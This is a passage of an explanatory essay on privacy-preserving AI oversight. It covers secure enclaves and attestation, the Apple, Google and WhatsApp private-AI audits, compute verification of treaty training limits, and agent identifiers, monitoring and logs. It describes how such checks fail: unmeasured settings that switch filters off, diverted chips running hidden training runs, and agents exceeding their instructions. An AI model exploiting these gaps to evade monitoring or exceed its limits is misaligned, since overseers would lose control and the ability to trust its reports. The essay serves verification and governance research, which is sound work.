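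Trask and colleagues also warn that the tools are "morally agnostic". A company could process people's data without reading it and still use the results to manipulate them. Whoever chooses the rules that structured transparency enforces may not have consulted the people whose data is processed.

### Garfinkel's hope for better surveillance

Ben Garfinkel, a co-author of that framework, had argued in his 2018 talk that better technology could make surveillance both less intrusive and more accountable. Technology can create privacy, though it is usually described only as eroding it. In *The Privacy Paradox*, Wittes and Liu (2016) note that many teenagers look up medical questions online because they would rather have a company track them than ask a parent or a doctor. Garfinkel hopes designers can produce similar gains on purpose.

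One example is a thief who robs three banks. To find out which phones were near all three, the police would traditionally collect every record from the nearby phone masts, covering tens of thousands of people. Researchers showed in 2014 how to find the numbers that appear on all three lists without revealing any others. Suppose each mast recorded 20,000 of a region's 2 million phones. If people were near the banks by chance, about two innocent phones would appear on all three lists (2 million × 0.01³). With only two robberies, about 200 would appear on both. So this kind of search protects innocent people much better when the police have several clues to combine.

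Such searches can use secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. Suppose three colleagues want to know their total pay. Each splits her salary into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one, and gives one to each of the others. Each then announces the sum of the three numbers she holds, and these sums add up to their total pay. Nobody has revealed her salary, but the result can still reveal information about the inputs, since any two colleagues could subtract their own pay from the total to find the third's.

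Garfinkel's other main example is detecting tax fraud. A method from 2015 compares companies' private accounts and reveals only the mismatches, such as a purchase that no seller reported. He believes the Estonian government has used it.

Automation could also make the watchers easier to check. Governments often keep their methods secret because people could get round them if they knew the details. Garfinkel describes work by Joshua Kroll, who showed that an agency could often prove it was following an approved procedure without publishing that procedure. Software is also less prone to some human abuses, such as analysts at the US National Security Agency looking up their partners and former partners, which happened often enough to get the nickname "LoveInt". A program's error rate is also easier to measure than each police officer's.

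These are good reasons to think the conflict between security and privacy can be eased, but in both searches the police or tax office could define in advance what they were looking for. They knew which banks had been robbed or what a false account looks like. Somebody planning a new kind of attack may not match any pattern. Less intrusive searches may also lead to more searching. Officers can open only a few bags at a railway station, while dogs could check every passenger, so far more people would be searched, though each search would reveal less.

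Some of the technology is also too slow. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, which would be ideal for private AI. But Buterin wrote in April 2026 that it requires so much extra computing that anyone who could afford to run a model this way could also run it on their own machine. This explains much of the interest in secure enclaves, which protect data with special hardware and run much faster.

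### People, companies and states

Most of the arguments for privacy so far concern people, who are weaker than the institutions that watch them. Most of what those institutions could learn about them has nothing to do with public safety. Companies and states want privacy for different reasons, so an argument for protecting a patient's medical records doesn't automatically apply to a laboratory's training records. Buterin accepts this and supports some limits on privacy for large corporations and powerful individuals, according to The Daily Hodl's *Vitalik Buterin Says Rise of AI Means Need for Crypto Privacy* (2025).

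A company's case for secrecy is mainly commercial. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that AI companies fear losing insights that give them an advantage over competitors. Society has some interest in protecting these insights, since companies would invest less if rivals could copy everything. Model weights are a special case, because a thief could use them to do harm. But a company has no back stage in Goffman's sense, and its secrets may include dangers to other people. So it is reasonable to ask a company to prove much more about its training runs than a customer should have to prove about a conversation.

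The two kinds of secrecy are easy to confuse because AI companies hold both their users' conversations and their own research. A company could show an auditor how it trained a model without showing any users' chats. If it refuses, citing users' privacy, the auditor should ask which users' data the training records contain and whether the company can remove it.

A state's secrecy can protect its whole population, since a government that reveals the weaknesses of its military computers may invite an attack. But a state also has police and prisons, so its secrets can hide abuses that no company could commit. Its citizens may need to know whom it watches and under what rules, while a foreign rival may need to know only that the state hasn't started a forbidden training run.

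An inspector can also have secrets to protect. Harack's example is a test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons. The test may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass them. A good check would therefore hide the model from the inspector and the test from the developer. Harack thinks existing hardware can probably do this for commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break in.

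## Secure enclaves and what they can prove

Harack's test for knowledge of biological weapons requires a computer that can process both the developer's model and the inspector's questions without revealing either. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. It can give outsiders evidence of which software it loaded, so people who don't trust one another may be willing to send it their secrets.

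### How an enclave works

Normally, whoever controls a computer can read everything in its memory. A cloud company, for example, runs many customers' programs on one machine, and the software that manages them can read each one's memory. An enclave prevents the operator from reading the memory of the program inside it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains the main parts, which work together roughly as follows.

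1. **Isolated and encrypted memory.** The processor keeps other programs out of the enclave's memory and encrypts data before sending it to the separate memory chips. The encryption key stays inside the processor, where no software can read it. The operator can still see when the enclave uses memory, but not what it stores there.
2. **Measurement.** As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short number that works like a fingerprint, because changing a single letter of the software produces a completely different one. The hardware then folds each hash into a running total. If the total so far is *r* and the next program is *p*, the new total is H(*r*, H(*p*)), where H is the hash function. The final number depends on everything loaded and on the order, so an operator can't load something extra and then erase the trace.
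3. **A secret key in the chip.** The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that lets anyone recognise signatures from a genuine one.
4. **Attestation.** The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the versions of its own built-in software. The report can also include a public key that the enclave has just created and a random number that the outsider has just sent.
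5. **The outsider's check.** The outsider's software confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the measurement matches the expected one and that the chip's built-in software has no known flaws. It also looks for its own random number, since otherwise the operator could reuse an old report. It then encrypts its data with the enclave's public key, so that only the enclave can decrypt it.

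A model's owner can use the same check to protect the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the weights arrive encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only after checking the attestation. The cloud company can then run the model without being able to copy it.

Large models add a complication because they run on AI chips separate from the main processor. Nvidia's H100 can produce its own attestation and exchange encrypted data with an enclave on the processor. But a leading model usually needs many such chips, and the protection must cover all of them.

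### One request through a safety filter

Suppose a farmer asks a private AI service how a cattle disease spreads. A rule requires a filter to read every question and answer and block any help with biological weapons. The table shows how the question moves through a simplified service that runs the filter and the model inside enclaves.

| Step | What the user learns | What the company learns | What an auditor learns |
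|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes its software and the expected measurement | Which measurement to look for | Nothing about the user | What the software does, as far as reading and testing can show |
| The phone obtains an anonymous token and connects through another firm's relay | That the service will accept the phone | Who obtained tokens, but not which request used which token | Nothing about the user |
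| The phone checks the attestation and sends the encrypted question | That the expected software was loaded | When the question arrived and roughly how long it is | The same as the user, by requesting a separate attestation |
| The filter reads the question, the model answers, and the filter reads the answer | Nothing yet | Nothing about the contents | Nothing about this question |
| The enclave sends the reply and deletes both texts | The answer or a refusal | When the reply left and roughly how long it is | At most a total, if the software counts requests and refusals |

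The company therefore enforces the rule, and the auditor can check the arrangement, without either of them reading the conversation. The rule also determines what happens after the filter blocks something. The software could refuse the request and keep no record, or, as Gloria Z suggests, it could pass the conversation to a second private system that decides what to do, with its own limits on what people may see. If that system can send conversations to a human reviewer, the farmer's privacy depends on how often the filter wrongly flags conversations about cattle as being about weapons.

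A filter that refuses harmful requests but keeps no records would miss a plan spread over several questions, as Buterin's anonymous access would. It would also leave no evidence. OpenAI's reviewers could ban the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account because they could see whose it was and what it contained. A service that deletes everything might have refused the worst requests, but it would have had no records to send to the police.

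A later update could also turn the filter into a surveillance tool, for example by making it report political opinions. The measurement would change, so outsiders would know that the company had altered the software, but someone would have to examine the new version to find out how.

Filters of this kind already run inside enclaves, so the approach is practical. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports that Google's service passes each answer through enclaves that check it against Google's policies and look for copyrighted material. WhatsApp's message summaries have a similar "Output Guard" model, which NCC Group (2025) included in a security audit. A security audit doesn't measure how many dangerous requests such a filter would catch.

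### Apple, Google and WhatsApp

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promises that the servers keep nothing from a request after answering it, that even its administrators can't look inside a running server, and that an attacker can't single out one user's requests. The company also publishes the server software so that outsiders can inspect it.

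*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) is the first outside analysis of the software on Apple's devices that contacts these servers. The researchers took the software apart and confirmed that it uses the protocol Apple describes. The answers they received didn't depend on earlier requests, which is consistent with the servers keeping no data, although a server could also store requests and never use them. In some respects the service checked its access tokens less strictly than Apple's documentation says. They also found that a device decides in the background whether to send a request to the cloud, and that users have no setting to keep everything on the device.

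Outside inspection of the servers has found at least one serious problem. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records a flaw in the server software that could have leaked sensitive information to an attacker with privileged network access. Apple has fixed the flaw and paid the researcher who reported it $150,000, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*.

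In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple's devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google hardware used for the service, and can add entries but not change old ones. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies wrote open-source software for the host machines, so outsiders can inspect that layer too. The full protections were due to arrive gradually over the summer. In July InfoQ (2026) described the expansion as a preview, and reported that Apple's own servers would continue alongside it and that an updated security guide was due later in the year.

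Google launched its own service, *Private AI Compute*, in November 2025, promising that users' data stays accessible to them and no one else, "not even Google". Anderson and colleagues at the security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days auditing the system and rated its most notable weaknesses as low risk or hard to exploit. They found strong protection against a rogue employee, but concluded that Google as an organisation could still expose the data if it decided to, because it designs the AI chips and runs the central system that determines which servers are genuine.

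The auditors also had to take some things on trust. They wanted to know whether a crashed program leaves behind a copy of its memory, which might contain users' data. They lacked permission to check this themselves, so Google staff crashed three programs while the auditors watched over a screen share. Google publishes hashes of its server programs, but its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) still listed outside inspection of the attestations as a plan for future releases.

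WhatsApp's owner, Meta, faces a harder problem of trust because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that the AI features will be optional and that people can keep their most sensitive chats out of them. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Meta also uses other companies for some tasks, with Fastly relaying the requests and Cloudflare keeping the public record of approved software.

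Meta hired NCC Group and Trail of Bits to audit the system, and their reports list 49 weaknesses in total, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. NCC Group found 21 and judged the overall privacy protection strong, though dependent on a few critical parts. Trail of Bits found 28, eight of them severe enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy guarantees, according to its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Its *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists an attestation with no guarantee of being fresh, which is the problem the random number is meant to solve. Meta dealt with all 28 before releasing the feature, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026).

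The audits show that a rich company using the latest hardware can still make serious mistakes, and that outsiders can find them if the company lets them look. They don't rule out further mistakes. WhatsApp added a private AI chat in May 2026, according to AI CERTs. SC Media UK has since reported research on a weakness in how such systems tie an attestation to a particular connection, and says the weakness affects WhatsApp's service.

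### Loaded, obedient and alone

An AI company that promises to run only filtered models makes three claims: that it loaded certain software, that this software does what the rule requires, and that nothing else ran. Each claim needs its own evidence, as with a fishing net. A tag can show that it is the net the authorities approved, but someone still has to measure the mesh to know that it lets small fish escape, and neither check reveals whether the crew keeps another net below deck.

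Attestation is good evidence that certain software was loaded, provided that the measurement covers everything that matters. Gloria Z thinks gaps in the measurement may be the most likely way for such a system to fail, and notes that Trail of Bits stressed the same danger in its WhatsApp audit. If a setting can turn the filter off and the measurement leaves that setting out, a filtered and an unfiltered service will produce the same attestation. The measurement also describes the software only at launch, and a flaw in the operating system could let somebody change it afterwards.

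People have to investigate whether the software obeys the rule. Attestation lets them be fairly sure that the program they inspect is the one the company is running. But the flawed version of Apple's server software was genuine Apple software, so even a correct attestation would have given no warning of the flaw.

Gloria Z gives an example in which an enclave works as intended but the user's data still leaves it. A user runs an OpenClaw agent in an enclave on Amazon's computers and confirms that it is running the right software. Amazon can't read the user's data, but the agent sends its prompts to Claude, which runs elsewhere, so Anthropic can read them. Anyone who read the agent's program would have known that it would send the data out.

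Auditors usually read source code, which a company then compiles into the program that the machine runs. Without a way to check this step, the company could add something after the auditors finish reading. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that gives exactly the same result every time, so that several parties can build the program and compare hashes. Dittmar and colleagues found that outsiders can't yet rebuild Apple's software this way.

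A safety filter is harder to audit than an ordinary program because it is often a trained model. An auditor can confirm from the code that the filter examines every question, but its decisions depend on its weights, which nobody can read like a set of rules. The auditor therefore has to test the filter on many examples, and can then use attestation to confirm that the company is running the version that passed. Similarly, for an agent that might exceed its instructions, an enclave can help show which model, tools and restrictions the owner loaded, but not what the model will do when it reads a web page that nobody tested it on.

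Attestation can't prove that the operator ran only the approved program. The operator could start a second program beside it, or use other chips entirely, and neither would appear in the approved program's report. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator diverted 1% of this capacity, or 10¹⁷ operations a second, it could in about 116 days do 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit on training runs in the treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. So enclaves alone can't rule out an undeclared training run, and inspectors would also need some way to account for all the chips.

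### Chip makers and whoever holds the machines

An attestation is only as reliable as the company that made the chip. If that company kept copies of the secret keys, or certified a false key, it could produce convincing reports about software that no enclave had loaded. It could also build a hidden channel into the chip. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, since chip designs and factories are mostly closed to them.

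Apple tries to reduce this risk in Google's data centres. For the components that could do the most damage, its checks rely on at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest company shouldn't be enough to deceive a user's phone. This is a sensible precaution for an iPhone owner, but it would be less convincing to the Chinese government, because Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Google are all American companies and the US government might put pressure on several of them at once. An American inspector would presumably have the same doubt about chips from two Chinese firms.

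Gloria Z hopes that open chip designs will eventually help, and points to projects such as OpenTitan, parts of which are already in commercial products. Rivals can inspect an open design together for hidden features, but they would still need to know that the factory had followed the design and that nobody had replaced the chip on its way to the data centre.

Physical custody of an enclave matters as much as its manufacture. Engineers designed enclaves mainly to resist hostile software, such as a program run by a dishonest administrator. Researchers have repeatedly broken their protections, and an attacker with physical access has more ways to do so. The blog Unmitigated Risk (2026), whose author believes in the technology and admires how the messaging app Signal uses it, says that the list of vulnerabilities grows every year. Manufacturers can fix many of these vulnerabilities, but a check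 is then useful only if it rejects machines without the fix.

In an ordinary data centre, locked cages and cameras protect the machines from a dishonest technician, but not from the organisation that owns the building. Under a treaty, the government with the most to hide might control the building, have months alone with the hardware and employ excellent engineers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that strongly recommends enclaves for protecting the most dangerous models from theft but requires them to include defences against physical attack.

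The same enclave can protect a WhatsApp user well but give an arms inspector poor evidence. The user mostly wants to stop curious employees and hackers, and the company would lose customers if it were caught cheating. The inspector has to consider a state that would gain a great deal from cheating and might never be caught.

### The price of a mathematical proof

A company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that an answer came from a particular model, without revealing the model's weights. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the hardware that produced it or the chip's maker.

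Gloria Z says that producing such a proof slows a model down by several orders of magnitude. If it ran 1,000 times slower, an answer that normally takes two seconds would take 33 minutes, and a company that needed 10,000 chips to serve its users would need 10 million to prove every answer.

An enclave avoids most of this overhead because the chips run the model as usual, with encryption and checks added. These additions create some overhead, but Google's private service runs on infrastructure that can answer millions of queries a second. No company could offer a similar service today if every answer needed a zero-knowledge proof.

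The proof by itself also would not hide the farmer's question from the company, which would need it to run the model and construct the proof. It would not show what the company's other chips were doing, either. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for small facts about the person asking, such as Buterin's proof of age, which an enclave could check before passing a question to the model.

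## Checking how computing power is used without seeing the work

Compute verification means checking claims about how an operator uses its AI chips, if possible without seeing the models or data. It tries to cover all the chips in a data centre, whereas an enclave can show which program it loaded but not what the chips next to it are doing. Two governments could use compute verification to enforce a limit on training runs, and a regulator could use it to check what a single company reports.

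### Why inspectors would start with the chips

Building AI takes data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can email data or an algorithm across a border, but an advanced chip is a physical object that somebody has to buy, house and power. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, therefore consider compute the easiest of the three to control. Inspectors can count chips, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

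Gloria Z suggests that chips may be AI's closest equivalent to the fissile material in a nuclear bomb, but expects AI to be much harder to control. A finished model is easy to copy, so inspectors need to detect a forbidden training run before copies spread.

AI does not always need special chips. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it would neither intrude on smaller users nor check what they do.

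A company with chips that nobody monitors could break even rules that don't mention compute. For example, it could promise to wait three months before using a new model in its own research, then use those chips to do so sooner. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on AI research has this weakness. As a first step, Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the figures.

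### Declaring, sampling and re-running

Suppose a treaty lets a country's data centres run approved models but not train new ones, and a rival wants to check that the country is complying. Most designs for such checks follow roughly the same steps.

1. The operator declares its jobs. An entry might state that certain chips ran a certain model at a certain time, and that a given input produced a given output.
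2. The operator commits to its records. They contain trade secrets and customers' conversations, so it keeps them and sends the inspector only a hash of each one. The inspector can't read a record from its hash, but if the operator later changes the record, the hash will no longer match.
3. The inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to take the matching records to a guarded facility that both sides trust. If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator fails the check.
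4. Computers in the facility run the same model on the same input and compare the result with the recorded output. Software then checks whether the rules allowed the job.
5. Only a short answer leaves the facility, such as a pass or the hash of a suspicious record.

Sampling is what might make this affordable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, and every check of a false record exposes it, the chance that *n* random checks will find at least one is

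1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 300 random checks, an inspector has a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of records. A problem that affects 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. These figures don't depend on the total number of records, so the number of checks needn't grow with the amount of compute, as Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. But sampling is poor at finding rare problems. If only one record in a million is false, 3,000 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding a false one.

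Re-running a computation may not give the same result, because chips round as they go and the rounding depends on the order of the sums. For example, if a calculator that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds down to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 101. In a language model, a difference like this can change one word and then every word after it.

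The order of the sums depends partly on how many requests a chip handles together. Cankaya proposes that operators record that number, along with settings such as chip type and software version, so that the facility can reproduce the arithmetic exactly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented work on a prototype that also overcomes the problem.

Some honest records would probably still fail. If one in 1,000 did, 3,000 checks would produce about three false alarms. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating. But if they excused every fault, a cheater could blame violations on faulty equipment. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate failed checks, and nobody has yet written that procedure.

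The scheme also creates a privacy problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an operator must store everything it has hashed for as long as the agreement requires. That conflicts with services like Apple's, which promise to delete each request after answering it. Foreign inspectors would never see the users' conversations, but the company would have to keep them, and thieves could steal them. A shorter storage period would reduce this danger but leave inspectors less time to return with better software.

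### Accuracy, compliance and completeness

Gloria Z divides the problem into three parts.

- Accuracy means that the declared jobs really ran as described.
- Compliance, which Gloria Z calls policy-adherence, means that those jobs kept to the rules.
- Completeness means that no significant compute is missing from the declaration.

Sampling and re-running mainly test whether records are accurate. Compliance is harder to test for some rules than for others. A computer can easily check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation helped somebody build a weapon is much harder. Cankaya would let AI inspectors read the sampled records inside the sealed facility, but lists how to keep them from being deliberately deceived as an unsolved problem. A rule can also fail to achieve its purpose even when it is followed. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model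 used less than a certain amount of compute doesn't prove that the model is safe.

Completeness is the most demanding of the three. In Gloria Z's example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, hidden work using 1% of capacity would reach the proposed treaty's strict limit of 10²⁴ operations in roughly 100 days. To keep hidden work below that limit for a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.3% of capacity. With 100,000 chips, they could miss only 0.03%.

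A looser limit would be far easier to verify. If the treaty allowed 10²⁶ operations, the same hidden 1% would take about 32 years to reach it. But Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve quickly, letting developers build the same model with less compute. The limit would then have to fall, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller gaps.

Inspectors can look for a gap by adding up the chip-hours. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors have verified jobs that used 7.1 million, the other 100,000 are 1.4% of the total, which is more than the strict limit allows. But an honest operator could easily leave a gap of this size, because chips break down and wait for data. Inspectors would need other evidence that the chips were idle during the missing hours.

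### Ways to close the gap

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It hashes everything that passes and removes places in the traffic where somebody could hide a message. The operator could still do secret work but would find it hard to get the results out, because it would later have to explain the traffic that carried them. The inspector receives only hashes, and the operator gets a copy of them. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device can't find a second data centre, and the inspector would need other tools to judge whether the recorded work was allowed.

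Scher and Thiergart find it especially promising to limit the links between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with everything else. If the outside link carried 10 megabytes a second, it could transmit 50,000 word fragments a second, assuming about 200 bytes per fragment, as Cankaya and colleagues do for chatbot traffic. But chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. Sending a 200-gigabyte update once over that link would take more than five hours.

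Inspectors could enforce such a limit without seeing any code. But at the speed in Gloria Z's example, a single group of 128 chips could do 10²⁴ operations in about 90 days without exchanging anything with other groups. The method therefore works better for preventing very large training runs than for enforcing the strict limit.

Inspectors could also fill a machine's memory with random data and then request pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If the machine returns them fast enough, it must still be holding the data, so it has no room for a hidden model. Cankaya treats this test as optional because telling one machine's memory from its neighbour's may require a separate probe on every server.

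Power use offers a cruder check that reveals little about the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current in an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and non-AI work. In some recordings, researchers hid training inside a job declared as inference. A detector for such cases would need a very low false-alarm rate. If each chip set off one false alarm a month, 10,000 chips would produce more than 300 a day. Inspectors might therefore use alarms to choose which jobs to re-run, rather than as proof.

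*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that a power meter alone can't confirm that the declared work took place. The meter is also imprecise. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of at most 10% error when estimating computation from power. In Gloria Z's data centre, 10% of capacity would reach the strict limit in less than 12 days. Power readings can expose a careless lie about a data centre's workload, but they are far from precise enough to show that the declaration is complete.

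### Four published designs

The four main designs combine these tools differently.

| Design | What it needs | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers: features inside chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying | Results of confidential analysis, plus whatever people reveal | Staff-based layers could start soonest; operators could probably get round the technical ones without much more research |
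| Scher and Thiergart | Chip tracking, inspections, and either partial re-running or limits on network links | Where chips are and whether they are doing large training runs; visits reveal more | Inspections could start at once; one add-on device might take under two years; most other methods need years |
| Harack and colleagues | Existing enclave features or new network devices, plus a neutral data centre and constant monitoring of the hardware | Hashes and test results | Network devices perhaps in several months; checks on data centres within a few years, given serious effort |
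| Cankaya | Network taps, guards, and separate checking computers for each side | Hashes and a minimal verdict | A working draft; the goal is to install it in weeks or months |

The designs differ most over whether rivals can trust the same chip. Features inside the chip could give the most detailed evidence, but Harack and colleagues expect new ones to take several years to spread, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya would have at least three sets of computers from different suppliers re-run each sampled job, with one set trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party, so that the two sides wouldn't need to trust the same processor. A verdict would leave the facility only if all the sets agreed.

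Each side could still use fast commercial chips that it doesn't trust. A small, simple device would send the chip a job's input, but not the operator's claimed output, and then compare the chip's output with the claimed one. A compromised chip couldn't copy the claimed output because it would have no access to it.

The facility's location is a harder political choice. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. It would hold secrets from several countries, so a single break-in could be disastrous. Cankaya would keep the checking computers inside the operator's own building, perhaps in as few as three racks, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. But every monitored site would then need its own guarded facility. Cankaya hasn't settled which arrangement is safer.

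Baker and colleagues rely less on any one machine and propose six layers of verification. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that using several would make cheating much riskier. If three layers each missed half of all violations, and their failures were independent, all three would miss only one violation in eight. In practice, the failures may well be correlated, because a government that can deceive the sensors may also be able to frighten the whistleblowers.

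Scher and Thiergart hope that inspectors can make up for missing technology if countries let them see more. This may be the most practical advice for an agreement that countries need soon, but it weakens the case for the privacy strategy. Visits and interviews are available now but can expose a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty, and the methods that reveal least need the most work. David (in Somerville) (2026), who isn't an expert in the field, similarly thinks in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres turn back on.

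Cost could also determine whether these designs are adopted. Cankaya expects that a system will have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically and commercially acceptable. For $10 billion of hardware, that means less than $1 billion, and ideally less than $100 million. These are goals, and the draft doesn't yet specify a complete system whose cost could be estimated.

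Sampling might eventually make zero-knowledge proofs practical too. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds on one older Nvidia chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 word fragments. That is far too slow for every request, but the chip could produce 300 proofs in about 67 hours. With such proofs, nobody would need a shared facility. But the leading models are much larger, and the proofs use whole numbers, so their results don't exactly match the rounded arithmetic of an AI chip.

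### The first field tests

Engineers began testing parts of these systems on real hardware in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo also works on power analysis and memory tests. In July 2026, leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, and Amodo presents its work as a response.

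The start-up Lucid is building a test site with 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The chips will do ordinary work while Lucid uses its equipment to try to verify where they are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute will plan attacks on the equipment without showing Lucid the plan beforehand, and the results will become public even if the equipment fails. This is a much better test than a demonstration by Lucid itself.

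The project is due to last 18 months, and Lucid says it is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Scaling it from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem. Lucid also cites a status report in which Amodo rates several necessary parts as not on track, including the security of the computers that re-run jobs and assurance that workers have installed the network taps properly. According to the report, nobody had begun attacking a re-running system to find its weaknesses.

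Researchers also lack places to experiment. Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers them free space in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish their findings, but it doesn't guarantee access to AI chips there. Harack and colleagues said that checks on data centres would take a few years of serious effort to develop. The pilots suggest that this effort has started on a very small scale.

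### Compute verification on the three test cases

Compute verification is best suited to catching an undeclared training run on known chips. To hide the run, the operator would have to disguise it in the records, conceal it from the network taps and explain the missing chip-hours. Doing all three would be hard for a large run if the equipment worked as planned. These checks would miss chips that inspectors don't know about, so every design also needs some way to track chips or find hidden sites.

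Random sampling would do little to catch a person using a model to prepare an attack. If ten of a company's million daily conversations concerned attacks, 3,000 random checks would have about a 3% chance of including any of them, and the inspectors might not look until weeks later. Sampling is much better at checking a rule that applies to every conversation. If a company had promised to run a safety filter but switched it off for 1% of its users' conversations, 300 checks would probably reveal it. Someone running an open-weight model at home would use far too few chips for any of these systems to detect.

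An agent can exceed its instructions even when its operator has kept every promise about compute. If the agent is an approved model running on declared chips, its records would pass the accuracy test, because re-running the job would reproduce the misconduct. The records would help only after someone noticed that the agent had done something wrong. If the company had sent out hashes of its agents' inputs and outputs at the time, it couldn't later change the log undetected, and an investigator could re-run the job to find out which model, instructions and web pages led the agent to act as it did.

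## Finding misconduct among many agents

Someone has to notice that an agent misbehaved before anyone can investigate its records, and this is hard with millions of agents at work. Researchers have proposed labels that identify agents, live monitoring of their actions, and logs that are kept after the agents stop running. AI companies already monitor and log some of their agents, and several incidents in 2026 showed how such systems can fail.

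### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) examines all three measures. It focuses on agents that a company runs for its users, because that company can already see all of the agent's inputs and outputs.

An agent identifier tells other parties that they are dealing with an AI agent, and perhaps which one. For example, an agent buying a ticket on an airline's website could attach a short label to its request. The label could lead to an "agent card", which might list the agent's developer, its user, what it may do and how its underlying model performed in safety tests. The airline could turn away agents that don't meet its security standards. A regulator who heard that an agent was running a scam could trace the agent to the company behind it and ask for a shutdown. The identifier resembles Brin's digital licence, but Chan and colleagues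 leave open who should see the label and how much it should reveal. A bank may need to know whose agent is making a payment, while the person receiving the money may need to know only that an agent sent it.

In live monitoring, software checks an agent's activity as it happens and can block or pause it. The company doesn't have to keep any record, which matters to business customers with secrets. But the software has to decide immediately, so it works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted tools. It can also check many agents together, which helps because thousands of agents moving money quickly at the same time could crash a market, even though one doing so may be harmless. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing unusually large actions until the user confirms them, as banks do with suspicious payments.

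Logs help people investigate misconduct after it happens. The company's log can show how an agent got from its instructions to a harmful act, and the log of the website the agent used can show the act's effects there. Some harms, such as bias in an agent that hires staff, take years to appear, so a log may need to be kept long after its agent is gone.

| Measure | What the company running the agent sees | What the website or bank sees | What regulators and the public see |
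|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Nothing new, since it already knows the agent | That a request comes from an agent, and possibly whose | Totals, or the responsible company after a complaint |
| Live monitoring | The agent's activity as it happens | Only the agent's dealings with it | Nothing, unless somebody reports an alert |
| Logs | As much of the agent's history as it keeps | Its own fragment of that history | Whatever summaries or records the rules let them request |

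Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use these measures for unjustified surveillance, because an agent's records also describe its user. They propose limiting how many records anyone can obtain and how detailed those records are. For instance, a researcher might get only statistics, while an investigator who wanted a named user's log would have to show a compelling need or persuade an independent adjudicator.

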